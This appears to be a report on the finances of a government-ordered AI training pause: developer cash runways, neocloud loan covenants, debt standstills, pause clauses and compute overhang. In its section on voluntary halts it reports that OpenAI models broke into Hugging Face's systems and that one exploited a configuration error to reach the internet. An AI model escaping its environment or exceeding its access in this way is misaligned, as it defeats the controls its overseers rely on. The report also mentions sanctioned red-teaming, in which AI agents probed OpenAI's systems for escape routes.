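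### Would waiting make a pause harder?

A common worry is that each month of building makes a pause harder to impose. This is plausible, because new data centers give more lenders, landlords and employees a reason to object. NDTV reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will probably invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, or over $80 billion a month. Borrowing also spreads the financial risk to more investors. A pension fund that had no interest in AI policy in 2024 may care about it a great deal once it owns data-center bonds.

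For chips, though, the effect has a limit. Suppose the industry buys $50 billion of chips each month and they lose 35% of their remaining value each year. Their total value rises until it levels off at about $1.4 trillion, when the older chips lose $50 billion in value every month. Faster spending would raise that limit. Debts and building leases fall more slowly than chip values, so they are the stronger reason to expect opposition to grow.

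Others might hope that a credit slump would make a pause cheaper. If lenders had already stopped financing new sites, a broad freeze would halt less work. For example, if a slump cut planned investment from $1 trillion a year to $600 billion, a six-month freeze would halt $300 billion of work instead of $500 billion. The companies would also have less money for lobbying.

A slump seemed to be starting in the autumn of 2026. At least 47 large projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked during the year, Hindustan Times reported, and lenders had become much more reluctant. The neocloud Nebius had raised only about a fifth of the $250 billion it needed for its planned capacity. Support for construction limits grew over the same months, but New Mexico's politicians cited power and water as their reasons, not the lower cost of a pause.

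A slump could also make the remaining opponents more desperate. A company with plenty of cash can absorb the cost of a six-month freeze, but a neocloud close to default might not survive it. Politicians would be reluctant to add to job losses during a recession. A pause would probably cost least after lenders had accepted their losses and before companies began building again, but a government worried about an immediate danger could not wait for that.

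A slump might still give a government more bargaining power. Companies that needed public loans to survive would have to consider the government's conditions, which could include limits on training. Some of the companies with the most to lose from a pause might then agree to one in exchange for a loan.

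## How long could a pause last before firms or lenders fail?

The AI halts of 2026 lasted days or weeks and did little visible financial damage. A mandatory pause could last much longer. With the money it raised in November, Anthropic could probably pay its bills through a training pause of almost three years, even if its revenue halved. Some neoclouds could fail within months, because they depend on lenders who may refuse to renew their loans.

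### What the voluntary halts cost

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause applied to training aimed at deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The largest planned runs were still on hold on August 18, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

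OpenAI's September halt was wider. The company stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also stopped using those models internally. It resumed both on October 1, after 11 days, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Sales to customers apparently continued throughout.

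Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was longer than either of OpenAI's halts but probably interrupted less of the company's work, because most of its research machines could still run other experiments.

Press reports give no dollar figure for any of these halts. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but that cost included engineering work as well as lost training time. OpenAI's research computing was expected to cost roughly $25 billion in 2026, so even if every research machine had stood idle for the 11 days in September, the unused capacity would have cost only about $750 million.

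Anthropic's accounts don't show the cost of its delay separately either. Rijo reported that the company attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to expensive short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

The market reaction is hard to measure because neither company had listed shares at the time. OpenAI had planned to list in 2026, but Sam Altman said it postponed the listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The postponement was one of several pieces of bad news that caused AI bonds to fall in October. But in November investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic, above the planned range of $70 to $78, so a delay of some weeks had not deterred them.

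These halts are a poor guide to a year-long pause ordered by a government. Customers had little reason to leave, because both companies kept selling their models. Anthropic even released a new one, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, according to Observer. OpenAI's researchers also had urgent work during the September halt. They had teams of AI agents try to break out of the company's research systems and repaired the flaws the agents found.

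Lenders could also expect each halt to end as soon as the company had fixed the problem. A developer under a mandatory pause could not decide when to resume. Over a year, its customers could switch to rivals, its researchers could resign, and some of its suppliers' loans would come due.

### How long Anthropic's cash would last

A company's runway is how long its cash lasts at its current rate of loss. For Anthropic, the calculation is:

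Runway = cash ÷ (payments to suppliers + payroll and other costs − revenue after partner fees and marketing)

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and almost the same amount three months later. In November it sold new shares for $79.4 billion. (The total of $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) includes shares that existing owners sold.) Business partners, including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. After a $550 million underwriting fee, these sales would bring Anthropic's cash and short-term investments to about $237 billion.

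Payments to suppliers come to $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, then average about $117 billion a year through 2030.

Payroll has to be estimated by subtracting other expenses from Anthropic's third-quarter operating costs of about $17.5 billion. Computing cost $9.8 billion, the donation charge was $2.0 billion, and partner fees and marketing cost about $3.2 billion, if they took the same share of revenue as in the first half of the year. The remaining $2.5 billion a quarter, or $10 billion a year, covers payroll and everything else. Some of it may be pay in shares, which uses no cash, but the workforce is also growing quickly.

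If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat, it would take in $68 billion a year and keep about $55 billion after partner fees and marketing. If revenue halved, it would keep about $27.5 billion. At the 15% quarterly decline assumed earlier for a pause that stopped only Anthropic, revenue would halve in just over a year.

The payments to suppliers already cover the machines that serve customers, so the calculation should not also subtract the cost of serving customers from revenue. Counting it twice would make Anthropic look about $10 billion a year poorer.

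| Payments to suppliers | Flat revenue | Halved revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Early delivery: $70.7 billion every year | $26 billion a year short, lasts 9.2 years | $53 billion a year short, lasts 4.5 years |
| Full delivery: $117 billion every year | $72 billion a year short, lasts 3.3 years | $100 billion a year short, lasts 2.4 years |
| $70.7 billion in the first year, then $117 billion | Lasts 3.9 years | Lasts 2.8 years |

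The last row is closest to a training pause, because suppliers would keep delivering machines during one. In that row, the pause starts in October 2026 with the November money already in the bank. The early-delivery row would apply only if new capacity stopped arriving, as it might in a broad freeze.

At the full-delivery rate, the November share sales added about 17 months to the runway with flat revenue and 13 months with halved revenue. With only the June cash, and counting only the five largest deals at about $103 billion a year, the runway would have been 2.3 years with flat revenue and 1.5 years with halved revenue. Anthropic could receive up to another $12 billion if the underwriters use their option to buy more shares.

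The assumption of flat revenue may also start from too low a figure. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year on October 31, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. If revenue stayed at that level, the cash would last about 4.6 years. But Anthropic calculates that annual rate partly by multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), so one unusually busy month would inflate it.

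Anthropic could make its money last longer by leaving its SpaceX contract, which would save about $37 billion a year at the full rate. If revenue stayed flat, that would cut the full-delivery shortfall by about half until the contract would have ended, provided the payment schedule counts those fees in full. Anthropic could serve some of the affected customers with machines it no longer needed for training. It also had bank credit lines of about $15 billion at the end of September, based on the liquidity figure UA.News reported, and it can pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes.

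But a company usually gets into difficulty before its cash runs out. Suppliers that saw the balance falling might demand payment in advance, and banks might withdraw unused credit lines if the terms allowed it. The calculation also omits interest on Anthropic's bonds, retention pay and any taxes the company paid for employees whose shares vested at the listing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans its computing around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes. That gives it some protection, but its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, so a year with no growth was probably well below the case it planned for.

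Outsiders can't make a similar estimate for OpenAI, because its filing is confidential. It has also postponed the share sale that might have given it a cushion like Anthropic's. Unless it has raised a comparable amount privately, it would probably need help from investors or suppliers sooner than Anthropic would.

### Why a neocloud could fail first

A neocloud could default even while all its customers were still paying, because it may need to refinance a loan during the pause. Suppose it borrowed $2 billion against chips worth $2.5 billion, and the loan comes due four months into a pause. By then the chips are worth $2 billion, partly because they are older and partly because research machines have come onto the rental market. Nervous lenders will lend only 60% of the chips' value, or $1.2 billion. The neocloud has to find the other $800 million or default.

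Loan covenants can cause trouble even earlier. These are promises in a loan contract other than the promise to repay, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash or earning a certain multiple of debt payments. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can often demand the whole loan back at once, even if the borrower has made every payment on time.

For example, a neocloud might take in $2 billion a year, spend $600 million on running costs and owe $1 billion in debt payments. Its income after running costs would be 1.4 times its debt payments, above the 1.2 times its covenant requires. If a customer that supplied a fifth of its revenue let its contract expire and running costs stayed the same, that income would fall to $1 billion, just enough to make the debt payments but too little to meet the covenant.

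The lender may prefer not to demand repayment, because it would have to seize chips and sell them during a pause, when many other owners would also be selling. Lenders often agree to ignore a breach for a while in return for a fee or higher interest. But if the borrower has several lenders, one that refuses can cause the company to fail, because many loan contracts treat a default on one loan as a default on the others.

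The timing of debts matters as much as their size. The CoreWeave bonds that traded at distressed prices in the autumn are due in 2031 and 2032. Bondholders could not normally demand early repayment during a short pause if the company kept to the bonds' terms. But CoreWeave spends far more than it takes in, so it would have to borrow more or cut construction sharply. Its contracts with Microsoft and Meta should help it borrow. Smaller neoclouds without such customers could fail much sooner.

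Guarantees can affect how patient lenders are. If Anthropic stopped paying under the $63 billion chip deal, Broadcom would cover any shortfall between the chips' sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, UA.News reported. If Anthropic owed $10 billion and the chips sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. If the chips sold for $3 billion, Broadcom would pay $4.25 billion and the lenders would still lose $2.75 billion. The lenders would therefore have little reason to rush a sale, while Broadcom would owe more as the chips aged.

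### What breaks after three months, one year and three years

The table assumes a worldwide training pause during which developers can still sell their existing models. The Anthropic figures are calculated from the payment schedule in the last row of the runway table, and the chip figures are calculated by assuming that accelerators lose 35% of their remaining value each year. The rest of the table is based on judgment.

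| | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Uses $6 billion to $13 billion of cash | Uses $26 billion to $53 billion | Has about $67 billion left with flat revenue, or runs out after 34 months with halved revenue |
| OpenAI | Probably copes | Probably needs new investors or easier terms from suppliers | Probably survives only by renegotiating its main contracts |
| Google and Meta | Lose research time | Cut spending on new capacity | Remain solvent |
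| Neoclouds | Those with loans coming due may fail | Several break covenants or can't refinance | Most weaker companies have failed or changed owners |
| Lenders | Bond prices fall, but few borrowers default | Lose money on chip loans to weak borrowers | Lose money on buildings too, as tenants fail or leave |
| New accelerators | Lose 10% of their value | Lose 35% | Lose 73% |

Under a broad freeze, builders with unfinished sites and no rental income could reach the table's one-year stage within a few months. Established developers might last longer than the table indicates.

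A company's machines could stay in use after it failed. If a neocloud went bankrupt, its lenders or a new owner could rent out its chips, perhaps at a much lower price. Anthropic might even benefit from the cheaper capacity, at the expense of the failed company's lenders and investors.

### What happens when a long pause ends

Developers might end a pause with far more computing power than they had when it began. This buildup, known as a compute overhang, could let them progress faster afterwards and make up for some of the lost time.

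In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a developer whose computing power doubles every six months whether or not it trains anything. At full speed, the developer spends half of its computing on capability research and takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. If it starts a year late, it has four times as much computing at each stage. It can then follow the original path a year behind while spending an eighth of its computing on capability research instead of half.

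The developer could use the rest for safety research, for customers, or to go faster. In Gan's model, quadrupling computing doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. His equations imply that if the developer again used half of its computing for capability research, work that would have taken 18 months would take about 11. A one-year pause at the start would then delay the end by only about five months.

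Investors would benefit if revenue from new models returned sooner than the length of the pause suggests. But such a rapid return might alarm a regulator, who could lift the order in stages. A developer's cash would then have to last through the restart as well as the pause. Drilling companies faced a similar delay after their 2010 moratorium ended, when they waited months for permits.

The size of the overhang depends on whether anyone keeps paying for new machines. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate with or without a pause. But in a long training pause, developers might order less and lenders might stop financing new sites, which would slow growth. A broad freeze would stop most growth, though chip makers would still have better chips ready when it ended.

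An international pause could also break down before the companies ran out of money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to stop advancing while each worries that the other will continue in secret. If the country that is behind started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to notice and respond. If it started two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because its computing keeps growing.

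As that time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to discourage cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, cooperation can last 25.5 months, and halving the monitoring cost extends it to 31.8 months. Doubling that cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures are not forecasts. They come from illustrative assumptions, many based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact months.

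By the runway estimates, Anthropic's cash would last longer than 18.9 months, but some neoclouds could not survive that long. A pause could therefore bankrupt the weakest companies and still end because the governments no longer trusted each other.

If one country paused alone, foreign competition would probably limit how long the pause could last. In the same model, a rival six months behind takes about a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely.

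Stopping the growth of computing power would presumably make an agreement last longer, because a secret AI project would not keep getting faster. But that would require something like a broad freeze, which would do the most damage to builders and their lenders. Governments would have to choose between an agreement that is easier to trust and one that the industry can more easily survive.

### Keeping revenue during a pause

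Letting developers keep serving customers would do more for their survival than any debt relief. If an order also stopped Anthropic from selling its existing models, its cash would last about 2.2 years, compared with 3.9 years if revenue stayed flat. The company would also have to win back its customers after the pause.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a developer that first puts all its computing into safety research, leaving none for customers, and then resumes development. The version that gives up the least customer value takes 7.5 months and loses only 4.1% of what customers would have received over five years. But if Anthropic earned nothing for that long, it would use about $50 billion of its cash.

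A stricter version gives up 13% of the five-year value, including all the value customers would have received in the first two years. Two years without revenue would cost Anthropic about $208 billion, leaving it with less than $30 billion. A plan that gives up a fairly small share of the five-year value could therefore still bankrupt a company, because the company must pay its bills every quarter.

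Continuing to serve existing models during a pause would expose the public to risk. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. A training pause removes the danger of stronger models while it lasts, but the danger from existing models continues. Safety research could reduce that danger, and a regulator could still withdraw a model that proved especially dangerous.

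### Standstills, end dates and pause clauses

A debt standstill suspends repayments and stops lenders from seizing property for a set time. A bill to protect gold-mine owners from their creditors, which failed in Congress in 1943, had a similar aim. A standstill could save a sound company whose debt falls due at a bad time. Lenders would bear the cost first, because they would be repaid later and might get less. Pension savers whose funds own the loans would share the loss.

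A standstill would work much better for loans secured on buildings than for loans secured on chips. Suppose a neocloud owes $560 million on chips worth $650 million. Over a one-year standstill, unpaid interest at 9% would raise the debt to $610 million, while the chips would fall in value to about $423 million, $187 million less than the debt. If the same debt were secured on a $650 million building that lost 5% of its value over the year, the building would still be worth about $618 million, slightly more than the debt.

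A standstill also has to cover the whole chain of payments. If the government let developers stop paying rent but still required neoclouds to repay their loans, it would only move the failures from developers to neoclouds. The neoclouds' lenders might then need relief too. The government could limit the expense by suspending principal repayments while requiring borrowers to keep paying interest, as long as their customers kept paying them.

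A pause with a fixed end date would be cheaper than an open-ended one. If a borrower is short by $30 million a month and the pause will certainly end after six months, a lender knows that $180 million will cover the gap and can compare that sum with the value of the property before deciding whether to lend. If the pause has no end date, the lender can't tell how much the borrower will need and is more likely to refuse. Fixing the date costs no money, but the public would face more danger if the date arrived before researchers had solved the problem that led to the pause.

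A government could compromise by letting the order expire automatically unless officials renewed it for a limited period. Lenders would then plan for at least one renewal, so the expiry date would reassure them less than a firm end date. They might still prefer a renewable order to an open-ended one, since they would know when officials would next decide.

Pause clauses in new contracts would let a developer suspend some payments during a government-ordered halt. For example, a developer that stopped paying rent for six months could agree to extend its lease by six months. The supplier would still collect all the rent, but much later. If the supplier could otherwise earn 10% a year, $600 million of rent postponed by five years would be worth only about $373 million to it today. During the extension, the developer would also be paying the original price for outdated chips.

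Suppliers would therefore charge more for such a clause or ask for a standby fee during the pause. Developers would pay most of the extra cost at first and probably pass some of it on to customers. Unless the supplier's lenders accepted matching terms, the supplier would have to repay its loan on the original dates without the rent. Lenders might accept a clause that limited the suspension to six months, because they could require the supplier to keep enough cash in reserve to cover loan payments for that long.

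Pause clauses would take time to make a difference, because they would apply only to new contracts. Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If it began asking for them in December 2026, they would cover little of its capacity before the end of 2027.
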